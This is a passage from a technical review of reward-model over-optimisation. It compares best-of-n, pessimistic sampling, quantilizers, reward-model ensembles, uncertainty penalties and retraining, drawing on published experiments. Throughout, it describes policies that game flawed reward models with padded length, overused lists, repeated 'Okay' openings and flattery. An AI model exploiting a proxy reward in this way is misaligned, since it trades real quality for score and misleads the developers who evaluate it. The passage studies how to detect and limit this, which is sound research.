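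Aminian and colleagues also tested the language model Olmo-2 1B on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, drawing up to 256 answers to each. A language model judged how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model, Beaver 7B, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. But the scores with Beaver ranged only from about 0.48 to 0.52, compared with about 0.50 to 0.85 with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM 8B. Replacing the reward model made a far larger difference than changing how greedily the method chose answers.

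### Is best-of-n already close to optimal?

Three theoretical studies reach different conclusions about best-of-n. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) reach the most favourable one in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They measure success by win rate, the chance that a method's answer beats a single answer from the reference policy. They use this measure because preference comparisons show only which text is better, so stretching or squeezing the reward scale should not change how a method is judged.

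The win rate equals the average percentile of the returned text. Among all policies with a given KL divergence, the one with the highest win rate reweights each text by a factor proportional to exp(cu), where u is the text's percentile and c is some constant. Best-of-n uses a factor proportional to uⁿ⁻¹ instead, and its win rate is very similar at the same KL divergence. The largest difference is at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy wins about 67.6%.

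Gui and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to imitate best-of-8, so that it needs only one sample per answer. Their training method, BoNBoN, raises the probability of the best of eight answers and controls how likely that answer is relative to the worst. The resulting model won about 85% of comparisons with little change in answer length. DPO and IPO had similar win rates at some settings where they nearly doubled the average length.

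All of this assumes that the scorer ranks texts by their true quality. The experiments also used a single off-the-shelf reward model to define which answers were better. If the scorer is an imperfect proxy, the theory shows only that best-of-n is an efficient way to get texts that score higher on the proxy, and selecting for that score is what leads to over-optimisation.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drop this assumption and reach a less favourable verdict. They measure success by expected true reward, and the reward model's quality by its mean squared error, ε², on the reference policy's answers. Their limit on how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other is

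√(n × ε²)

and it grows with n. Best-of-n makes no text more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the texts it returns can be at most n times the original. With true rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical error ε of 0.05, this part is 0.1 at four draws and 0.5 at 100.

They also proved that such a decline can happen. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of texts correctly but overrates the other 1% by 0.5, which puts them at the top of the ranking. The mean squared error is only 0.0025, so ε is 0.05, yet best-of-100 returns an overrated text 63% of the time.

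Choosing the best n doesn't remove the problem entirely. In unfavourable cases, the shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring constants, a typical error ε of 0.001 would mean a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001. The number of draws affects both the chance of finding good answers and the reward model's influence, and no single number is ideal for both.

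### Pessimism at the moment of choice

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose separates the two jobs. It applies the χ² penalty, which χPO uses in training, while choosing among finished answers:

1. Draw a batch of answers and score them.
2. Find a cut-off λ such that the average of (r − λ)/β over the batch is 1, counting answers below the cut-off as zero.
3. Go through the answers one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ.
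4. Return the first accepted answer, or a spare one if the method accepts none.

For the four answers that score 1, 2, 2.8 and 3, a β of 1 puts the cut-off at about 1.27. If the method accepts an answer, it returns the highest-scoring one 43% of the time, the second-highest 38% and the third-highest 18%. As in training, the χ² penalty favours rare, overrated texts less than a KL penalty does. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because it treats scores as less trustworthy for texts that the reference policy seldom produces.

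The number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to the reward's range divided by β. The same technique applied to the tilted distribution could need a number that grows exponentially in 1/β. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the first needs tens of draws, while the second could need more than 20,000. For a fixed β, more draws do not weaken the guarantee, although actual performance can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level.

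The experiment used 20,000 sampled answers to each problem and gave best-of-n a budget of 8,192 samples. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH).

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimistic | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9% | −5.6% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
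| Gemma-RM (2B) | 5.6% | 4.1% | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.0% | 12.1% | 41.5% | 41.7% |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 12.4% | 13.1% | 26.7% | 21.7% |

The pessimistic method helped most clearly with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n was less accurate than the reference policy. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose its best β but kept n fixed at a very high value for best-of-n.

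Huang and colleagues' theory explains why the differences were small. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal policy returns only right ones and makes each of them more likely by the same factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then nearly optimal. They expect a larger gap where quality varies more finely, for example when graders assess the whole proof as well as the final answer, but they left testing this to later work.

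### A different measure of success

Adam Block, who helped develop the pessimistic method, returned to the question a year later. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) observe that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the pessimistic method in practice, with either higher accuracy or the same accuracy from fewer draws. They suspect the earlier theory measured the wrong things.

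Doubling every score leaves the choice of best-of-n unchanged but alters the squared error. Developers also train reward models on comparisons and never observe a true numerical reward. Sriraman and Block therefore measure a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking on pairs of answers from the reference policy, and success by win rate. If the disagreement rate is ε, the limit on best-of-n's shortfall has a part that grows as

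n × ε × log(1/ε)

and another that depends on how rarely the reference policy writes the answers a better policy would give. They proved that no method that only draws and scores answers can guarantee a substantially smaller shortfall than best-of-n with the right n.

"Optimal" here means optimal for the worst possible arrangement of errors. For a reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, the first part exceeds 1 at four draws if the unstated constant is 1, and a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Developers often gain from many more than four draws, presumably because real errors are less damaging than the worst case.

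Best-of-n still deteriorates when n is too large. To address this, Sriraman and Block looked for the policy with the highest proxy reward, subject to a penalty on probability above M times the reference policy's level. The solution is the familiar quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice, this means drawing n samples and picking one at random from the best n/M, rounded up, which is ordinary best-of-n for n up to M. Above M, more draws only make the top fraction more precise, and the guarantee no longer weakens with n.

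In the three-answer example, sampling from the top tenth gives an average quality of 1.98 once n is large, compared with at most 1.91 for best-of-n. The example suits the method, because the good detailed answers fill the top tenth almost exactly. Sampling from the top hundredth gives 1.80, and from the top thousandth gives zero, so the developer still has to choose M well. Sriraman and Block, whose argument is purely theoretical, expect best-of-n to remain the main method wherever developers don't need protection against drawing too many answers.

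They also proved that the pessimistic method can be worse than the quantilizer by any factor when win rate is the goal. This doesn't contradict the earlier result. Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally as losses, so it can favour the opposite choice from expected reward. Suppose ordinary answers are worth between 50 and 52 points, with an average of 51. A method that returns a 52-point answer 95% of the time and one worth 0 the other 5% wins about 95% of comparisons, but its answers average only 49.4 points.

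Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot that competes on style and helpfulness, but expected reward is better when a few answers could do serious harm. Sampling below the top score can also help most in those cases, which are where developers most need an alternative to best-of-n. The result that best-of-n is optimal for win rate is therefore least relevant there.

### Preferring typical answers

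In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025) still choose greedily, but they add a bonus to each answer's reward for resembling the other samples. Suppose one answer has a reward of 3.0 and an average similarity to the others of 0.2, while another has a reward of 2.5 and a similarity of 0.8. If the bonus equals the similarity, the totals are 3.2 and 3.3, so the method picks the answer with the lower reward.

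This protects against oddities like the over-optimised Reddit summaries, which looked nothing like the reference policy's usual output. It does little against flattery that appears in most of the samples, and it penalises unusually good answers as much as unusually bad ones. Sriraman and Block note that neither this method nor soft best-of-n has a substantially better theoretical guarantee than best-of-n.

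### Turning a misleading score around

All these methods assume that a higher score is good news over most of the range. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, let the data decide. Their method, developed at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, extends soft best-of-n by choosing among n answers with probabilities proportional to

exp( (a − 1) × log π₀(y) + w × r(y) )

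With a = 1 and w = 1/β, this is soft best-of-n. Increasing a favours answers that are likely under the reference policy, and a negative w favours answers with lower scores. The developer collects true scores for a small set of prompts, adjusts a and w to maximise the average true reward on them, and then keeps the weights fixed.

The researchers tested the idea on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads text and images, was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled answers and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. The researchers paired this model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. They tuned the weights on 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041.

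When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing on these questions, the best weight w on the reward model was negative, and accuracy rose above what the language model achieved alone. A version that allowed no negative weights gave the reward model zero weight in that range. Wang and colleagues describe that version as essentially HedgeTune.

Rejecting the reward model's choice can help when there are few alternatives. If a question has four options and the reward model picks the right one only 10% of the time, guessing among the other three is right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guess. An essay has countless alternatives, so ruling out a bad one does little to identify a good one. A single weight on the reward also can't correct a reward model that ranks ordinary texts well and overrates only a few at the top. A negative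 weight would favour the worst texts in the batch, while a positive weight would still favour the overrated ones.

In a second experiment, on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues combined scores from four small language models, each based on the probability that model assigned to the answer. One of the models wrote up to 200 candidate answers to each problem, and they tuned the weights on true scores from 200 problems. Some weights were again negative. With Qwen2-1.5B writing the answers, for example, Gemma-3-1B had a weight of −9.4 and Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, had a weight of 35. The negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma's scores were misleading by themselves, because the four models' scores probably contain much of the same information.

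The combined score usually did better than best-of-n with any single model's score or with their plain sum, and it improved more steadily as the number of candidates grew. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the answers, all the methods performed within a few percentage points of one another. Wang and colleagues had used true scores to correct the ranking, and with that correction, always returning the answer with the highest combined score was more accurate than sampling in proportion to the weights.

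## Is it better to correct the score than to sample below it?

When Wang and colleagues used true scores to correct the ranking, always taking the top answer worked better than choosing less greedily. This points to the strongest argument against lower-reward sampling, which is that avoiding high scores excludes good texts along with bad ones, whereas correcting the scores excludes only the doubtful ones.

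Suppose a reward model also estimates how uncertain it is about each text, and a developer subtracts that uncertainty from the score.

| Text | Score | Uncertainty | Corrected score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.6 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| C | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| D | 3.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| E | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| F | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

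Picking the text with the highest score returns A, which is worth 1.0. Picking at random from the three highest-scoring texts yields 2.5 on average, and leaving out A and picking at random from B and C yields 3.25. Picking the text with the highest corrected score returns B, which is the best text.

This kind of correction, called pessimism, depends on good estimates of uncertainty. If A's uncertainty were underestimated at 0.3, A would come first again with a corrected score of 4.7. A random pick from the three highest scores would still yield 2.5. Lower-reward sampling is therefore safer unless the developer can tell which high scores are wrong, in which case correction is better.

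As with soft best-of-n, a fair test compares the corrected score with the uncorrected score at its best setting, such as the best number of draws.

### Several reward models instead of one

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The example below uses a multiple of 0.5, which worked best in their best-of-n experiments.

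| Text | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Good summary | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.79 |

The mean favours the nonsense because one reward model's large error outweighs the other four scores. The other two rules favour the good summary.

The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and 44-million-parameter proxies in the main runs. In some runs, Coste and colleagues also reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. At 12,500 draws, the ensembles' gold reward exceeded the average for single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and by 70–75% with noisy ones. Quality did not decline under the lowest-score and variance rules, but it did under the mean when the labels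 were noisy.

Part of these gains may come from comparing at 12,500 draws, when a single reward model can be well past its peak. But ensembles also helped with more training data or larger reward models, including one nearly as large as the policy.

Taking the lowest score can fail because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so each reward model can have a different one for each prompt. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, its score is always the lowest and the ensemble is effectively a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

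### Errors that all the models share

Suppose k reward models have errors with the same variance v, and any two errors have a correlation of c. The error of their average then has variance

v × (c + (1 − c)/k)

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the variance of the error to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't reduce it below half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the tilted distribution. Optimising the average of more and more reward models approaches the result of optimising the true reward if their errors are unbiased, but over-optimisation persists if the models share errors.

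Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much real reward models have in common. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each copy into five reward models per task, making 25 for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

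Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often, including on summaries that models with different pretraining scored much lower. An ensemble built from a single pretrained model, like that of Coste and colleagues, therefore misses some errors that a more varied ensemble catches. Reddit summaries selected by the largest reward models beat the reference policy's in 85.3% of comparisons for the average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so these figures may be too high.

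Even the varied ensembles did not prevent several kinds of over-optimisation in reinforcement learning:

- About 8% of answers in the assistant data contained lists, but the share rose to about half for policies trained on the ensemble and on three of its members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

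Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases, but that their members can all make the same errors when extrapolating to texts far from the training data. The members also share the labellers' own biases, such as a taste for flattery, and more data will only make the models more confident.

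### Uncertainty from a single reward model

An ensemble also requires developers to keep several reward models in memory during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one. The last step of a reward model multiplies an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, by a list of learned weights. If e is the embedding of an answer, its uncertainty is

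b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where the matrix M sums up the embeddings in the training data and b sets the overall scale. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for relevance and one for formality, and the training data vary a lot in relevance but little in formality. If M has 100 on its diagonal for relevance, 1 for formality and zeros elsewhere, an answer with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b and one with (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b.

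Subtracting this from each text's score can be too cautious, because it assumes the worst about every text at once. A formal answer with embedding (0, 1) and an informal one with (0, −1) both receive the full penalty. But in this model, if the formal answer's score is too high, the informal answer's score must be too low.

Their method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), looks instead for the single set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. The resulting penalty is

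b × √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

where g is the average embedding of the policy's answers minus that of a set of reference answers. If the policy gives the formal and informal answers equally often, and the reference answers also average (0, 0), the penalty is zero.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on the Reddit summarisation data and on Anthropic's assistant dialogues. GPT-4 and human labellers compared their answers. In each comparison, the results that were neither wins nor losses were ties.

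| AdvPO compared with | Summaries: wins / losses | Dialogues: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 75% / 18% | 31% / 20% |
| Ensemble with a penalty on each text | 77% / 20% | 43% / 30.5% |
| Its own uncertainty as a penalty on each text | 67% / 30% | 36% / 24.5% |
| PPO with reference answers | 55% / 39% | 35.5% / 25% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 74% / 17% | 36.5% / 30.5% |

Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries comes from the reference answers. Without them AdvPO did far worse, and giving them to PPO narrowed the gap considerably. The fourth row is therefore the best measure of what the uncertainty estimate adds, and AdvPO is still ahead there on both datasets.

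In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) correct best-of-n using a single reward model. They train a small second network on ordinary answers from the policy to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar answers than for familiar ones, so its squared error can serve as a measure of uncertainty. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward and pick the answer with the highest result. The method needs no new labels.

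Their main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and OASST as the reward model. They trained the second network only on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell below shows the best accuracy at any number of draws, then the accuracy at 512 draws.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus uncertainty | Lowest uncertainty, ignoring the reward |
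|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the corrected score did better at 512 draws than the uncorrected score did at its best number of draws. This is good evidence for correction, because no choice of n would have let the uncorrected score match it. On the other two tests, the corrected score's lead at the peak was within the margin of error. The reward model was mostly misleading on those tests, and ignoring it and picking the most typical answer worked best.

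One of the paper's examples suggests that part of the gain comes from formatting. The reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was wordy and wrong, and it lacked the required final line. The correction moved it to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. A simple program could also have checked the format.

Yu and colleagues consider Huang and colleagues' pessimistic sampler too conservative, because it treats all rare answers as equally suspect. But Yu and colleagues' own network can also reject an excellent answer for being unusual. A larger network predicted the representations more accurately but gave worse results, apparently because it also predicted those of unfamiliar answers well.

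### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

Pessimism allows for gaps in what the reward model has learned, but retraining the model on comparisons of the policy's latest answers can fill some of them.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), to predict the benefit. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, and that α and β stay the same. Each round then covers d/k, and the total gain is

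k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the true reward. At a fixed distance, the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so each round helps less than the one before. Retraining does not improve the α term, which Gao and colleagues associate with selection for noise.

The formula overestimates the gain if a developer also trains for longer. With k rounds, the peak would be k times as far away in d and k times as high, so 100 rounds would multiply the best possible gain by 100. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds.

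Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model took the place of labellers. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

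Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. But a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, which was trained on the same amount of data. This suggests that it matters which texts people compare, as well as how many.

Restarting from the reference policy in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. A developer who plans to retrain the reward model therefore still has a reason to stop early, unless they are willing to discard the policy and start again.

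Retraining against known faults can lead to new ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write replies as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. By the end of training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and many asked several questions at once. The researchers made about 15,000 new comparisons and added them to the original 30,000 or so. In each new comparison, a high-scoring reply with none of the known faults beat a reply with at least one.

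The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data (78.6% compared with 78.5%). When a policy was trained on the new model, the score again rose while quality on a counselling benchmark rose and then fell. The faults were mostly different this time.

Their own remedy, Dynalize, corrects the score during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may write one new penalty for a fault the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model checks every answer and subtracts half a point for each fault it finds.

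| | Counselling: best, final | Creative writing: best, final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69, 3.37 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92, 3.80 | 62.1, 60.5 |

Even perfect early stopping with the reward model alone would have reached only 3.69 and 58.9, so the penalties did more than prevent the decline. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, but scores from another judge, Kimi-K3, showed a similar difference at the peak (4.13 compared with 3.85). The method can only respond to a fault after it has appeared in several answers, so it could easily miss a rare, dangerous answer.

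### Do middling and low-scoring texts help?

The Bradley–Terry formula gives developers a reason to include weaker texts as well as the policy's highest-scoring ones when they collect new comparisons. If a text's score is a weighted sum of its features, the predicted preference depends only on the features that differ between the two texts. Suppose an over-optimised policy ends every summary with a plea for help. Comparing these summaries with one another can't show whether readers like the plea, but developers can find out by comparing them with middling summaries that lack it.

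The low-scoring texts should not be too bad. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format and miss subtle differences in truthfulness if the rejected answers in its training data are all obviously bad. But if the preferred and rejected answers are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

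Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a similar trade-off in DPO training. They drew 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and picked seven: the highest, the lowest, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a preferred answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer two standard deviations below it gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%. The usual pairing of the highest and lowest answers did about three points worse. Pairing answers one and two standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%.

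The highest-lowest pairing also had the lowest training loss despite its lower win rate, which Xiao and colleagues suspect is a sign of overfitting. This supports replacing the very worst texts with moderately bad ones. But they were training policies and used the reward model's scores to pick the winner of each pair, so such pairs cannot correct the reward model's own mistakes. If the model scores padding too highly, the padded answer wins, and only a fresh judgement from a person or a better judge can reverse that.

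The best evidence about reward models comes from Wolf and colleagues, who found that a mixture of comparisons from all rounds did slightly better than the same amount of data from the latest round alone. Since earlier policies were usually weaker, the mixture probably contained more middling and low-scoring texts. But the experiment did not measure overfitting separately, and it did not test direct comparisons between old and new texts, because both answers in each comparison came from the same round. Including weaker texts is therefore a sensible precaution, but its effect on overfitting remains largely untested.

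### Telling excellent texts from good ones

Because errors among the highest-scoring texts do the most harm, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* that developers should concentrate on the best texts. In their case of proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, with Q(u) again the average quality at position u in the ranking, the tilted distribution's average quality is

∫ Q(u) × exp(u/β) du / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1)), for u from 0 to 1

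Suppose a reward model ranks the best tenth of texts correctly and reverses the order of all the others. At β = 0.1, average quality is at about the 64th percentile, compared with the 90th for a perfect ranking. At β = 0.02, it is at the 97th, compared with the 98th. For such a reward model, stronger optimisation improves quality, and sampling at lower rewards would only reduce it.

The formula ranks texts by proxy reward, so a reward model also needs to give bad texts low scores. A model that has learned to tell excellent texts from good ones may still rank worthless texts at the top, so comparisons with exploitative texts remain useful.

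Excellent texts are rare in the policy's own output, but taking them from a stronger model can give worse results. When the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on medical answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the policy won 22.4% of comparisons against Qwen3-8B. When they trained the reward model on the policy's own answers, the policy won 26.8%. Using both sets of answers raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on HealthBench, a benchmark based on doctors' criteria, unchanged. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features of the stronger model's writing. They note that other projects have succeeded with such texts by using up to 20 million examples.

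They therefore used the strong answers to improve checklists of explicit criteria. GPT-4.1 first wrote a checklist from the prompt alone. It then compared two strong answers and added or changed criteria to separate them. In one medical example, both answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot in a vein behind the eyes and scored 18 out of 20. A new criterion about urgent imaging helped separate them, because only one answer mentioned imaging.

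| Answers used to improve the checklist | Win rate, medical questions | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of great answers from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The improved checklists also delayed over-optimisation in longer training runs, though it still appeared eventually. GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench scores are more independent evidence. Even the best checklists often failed to separate two strong answers. On such pairs, the checklists' agreement with the judge rose from 40.3% to at most 49.2%, counting ties as mistakes.

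### Combining correction with restraint

Once a correction has removed the bad texts from the top, sampling below the top gives worse texts on average and has little benefit. In the opening example, the text with the highest corrected score is worth 4.5, while a random pick from the three with the highest corrected scores is worth 3.8 on average.

But a correction usually leaves some error, so it can help to use both remedies. If the reward model overrates a text by z, the tilted distribution multiplies that text's weight by an unwanted factor of exp(z/β). At β = 0.1, an error of 1 point gives a factor of about 22,000. Either halving the error or doubling β reduces the factor to about 150. Unlike halving the error, doubling β also weakens the preference for good texts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved more generally that the gap between optimising the proxy and optimising the true reward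 can grow exponentially with both the error and 1/β.

This helps to explain the PPO results of Coste and colleagues. Without a KL penalty, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the gold reward. At a KL divergence of 50 nats, a penalty of 0.01 subtracts 0.5 from the score and a penalty of 0.2 subtracts 10.

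Eisenstein and colleagues also describe the KL penalty as complementary to better reward models. Unlike an ensemble, it can limit errors that all the reward models share. But like the quantilizer's bound, it offers little protection against faults that are already common in the reference policy's answers. If the reference policy writes lists in 8% of its answers, as in the preference data, raising that share to 50% and changing nothing else adds only about 0.6 nats of KL divergence. A policy can therefore overuse lists well within an ordinary KL budget, even when the reward comes from an ensemble. To prevent that, someone has to notice the lists and change the score, with new comparisons or an explicit penalty.

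## How can one tell how far below the maximum to aim?

Every method of restraint requires someone to choose a setting, such as the number of draws n, the fraction q, the penalty strength β or the limit M in Sriraman and Block's version of best-of-n. But there is an argument from decision theory that nobody should need one.

### The case against holding back

If a developer's beliefs about the true reward are well calibrated, so that texts with an expected quality of 3 average 3, the developer should return the text with the highest expected quality. Picking at random among several texts yields the average of their expected qualities, which cannot exceed the highest. On this view, deliberately aiming below the maximum only compensates for poorly calibrated beliefs.

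A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, worked through this argument in *AISC team report* (2023). Even if the reward model's errors average zero, the highest score tends to be too high, because choosing the highest score favours texts whose errors are positive (the winner's curse). This bias disappears if each score is replaced with the expected true reward given all the scores, because these estimates already allow for the errors. The text with the highest estimate is then, on average, exactly as good as estimated.

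In one of the team's toy examples, the errors are normally distributed, but their typical size varies at random from text to text. The expected true reward is highest at a moderate score and falls back towards the overall average at very high scores, because those very high scores mostly belong to texts with large errors.

A simpler version with two kinds of text behaves much the same way. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for nine texts in ten and 3 for the rest.

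| Score | Chance that the text is one of the accurately scored ones | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 86% | 1.41 |
| 2.5 | 74% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 52% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.51 |

A developer who knows these distributions but cannot tell the two kinds of text apart should return a text that scores about 2.5. Expected quality passes 1.55 again only at scores above 15, which about one text in 20 million reaches. Aiming for 2.5 is lower-reward sampling, but the developer does it to maximise expected quality and has no reason to choose at random.

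### Why developers seldom have such beliefs

The calculation requires knowing how the errors behave among high-scoring texts, where developers have the least data. Suppose the developer in the example believes that one text in a hundred has large errors, when the true figure is one in ten. The best score to aim for then appears to be about 3.35, with an expected quality of 2.32. Texts with that score actually have an average quality of 1.12, which is less than the 1.55 available at a score of 2.5. The developer has repeated the original problem by maximising a faulty estimate of the true reward. The AI Safety Camp team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law and doubts that adding further layers of beliefs about beliefs would help.

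Abram Demski had written that Bayes' rule defeats regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Experience can correct a developer's estimates for common scores, but not for extreme scores that have hardly ever occurred. Bayesian methods also usually need the truth to be among their hypotheses.

Even then, spreading belief over several candidate reward functions may favour a text that the true one scores poorly. Suppose a developer gives the true function a weight of 40% and two wrong ones 30% each. A text that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on each of the others has an expected value of 0.6. It beats a text that scores 1 on the true function and 0.2 on each of the others, which has an expected value of 0.52. Demski expects real candidates to disagree less than this, because they are all fitted to the same human judgements.

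Demski likes quantilizers because greater certainty about the reward justifies stronger optimisation. To apply that idea, a developer needs a measure of how reliable the reward model is and a rule that uses this measure to set how strongly to optimise.

### Setting q from the reward model's average error

Gillen's 2023 post uses a bound on the reward model's error on ordinary options to set how strongly to select for high scores. The simplest version relies on the quantilizer's guarantee that average true reward is at least the average score of the top fraction q minus k/q, where k is the average overrating, with underrated texts counted as zero. The best q maximises this guarantee. The table shows the best q for normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

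| Average overrating k | Best q | Average score | Guaranteed average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 40% | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 3.03 | 2.72 |

At the best q, the lowest score the quantilizer accepts equals the guaranteed average. This is because adding a text to the pool raises the guarantee if the text scores above it and lowers the guarantee if the text scores below it.

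The first row fits a reward model whose scores contain equal amounts of quality and normally distributed noise. If the noise is independent of quality, the top 40% of texts have an average true quality of 0.49, while the top 1% average 1.33. A developer who follows the rule gives up most of the available improvement to guard against a worst case in which all the overrated texts are among those selected.

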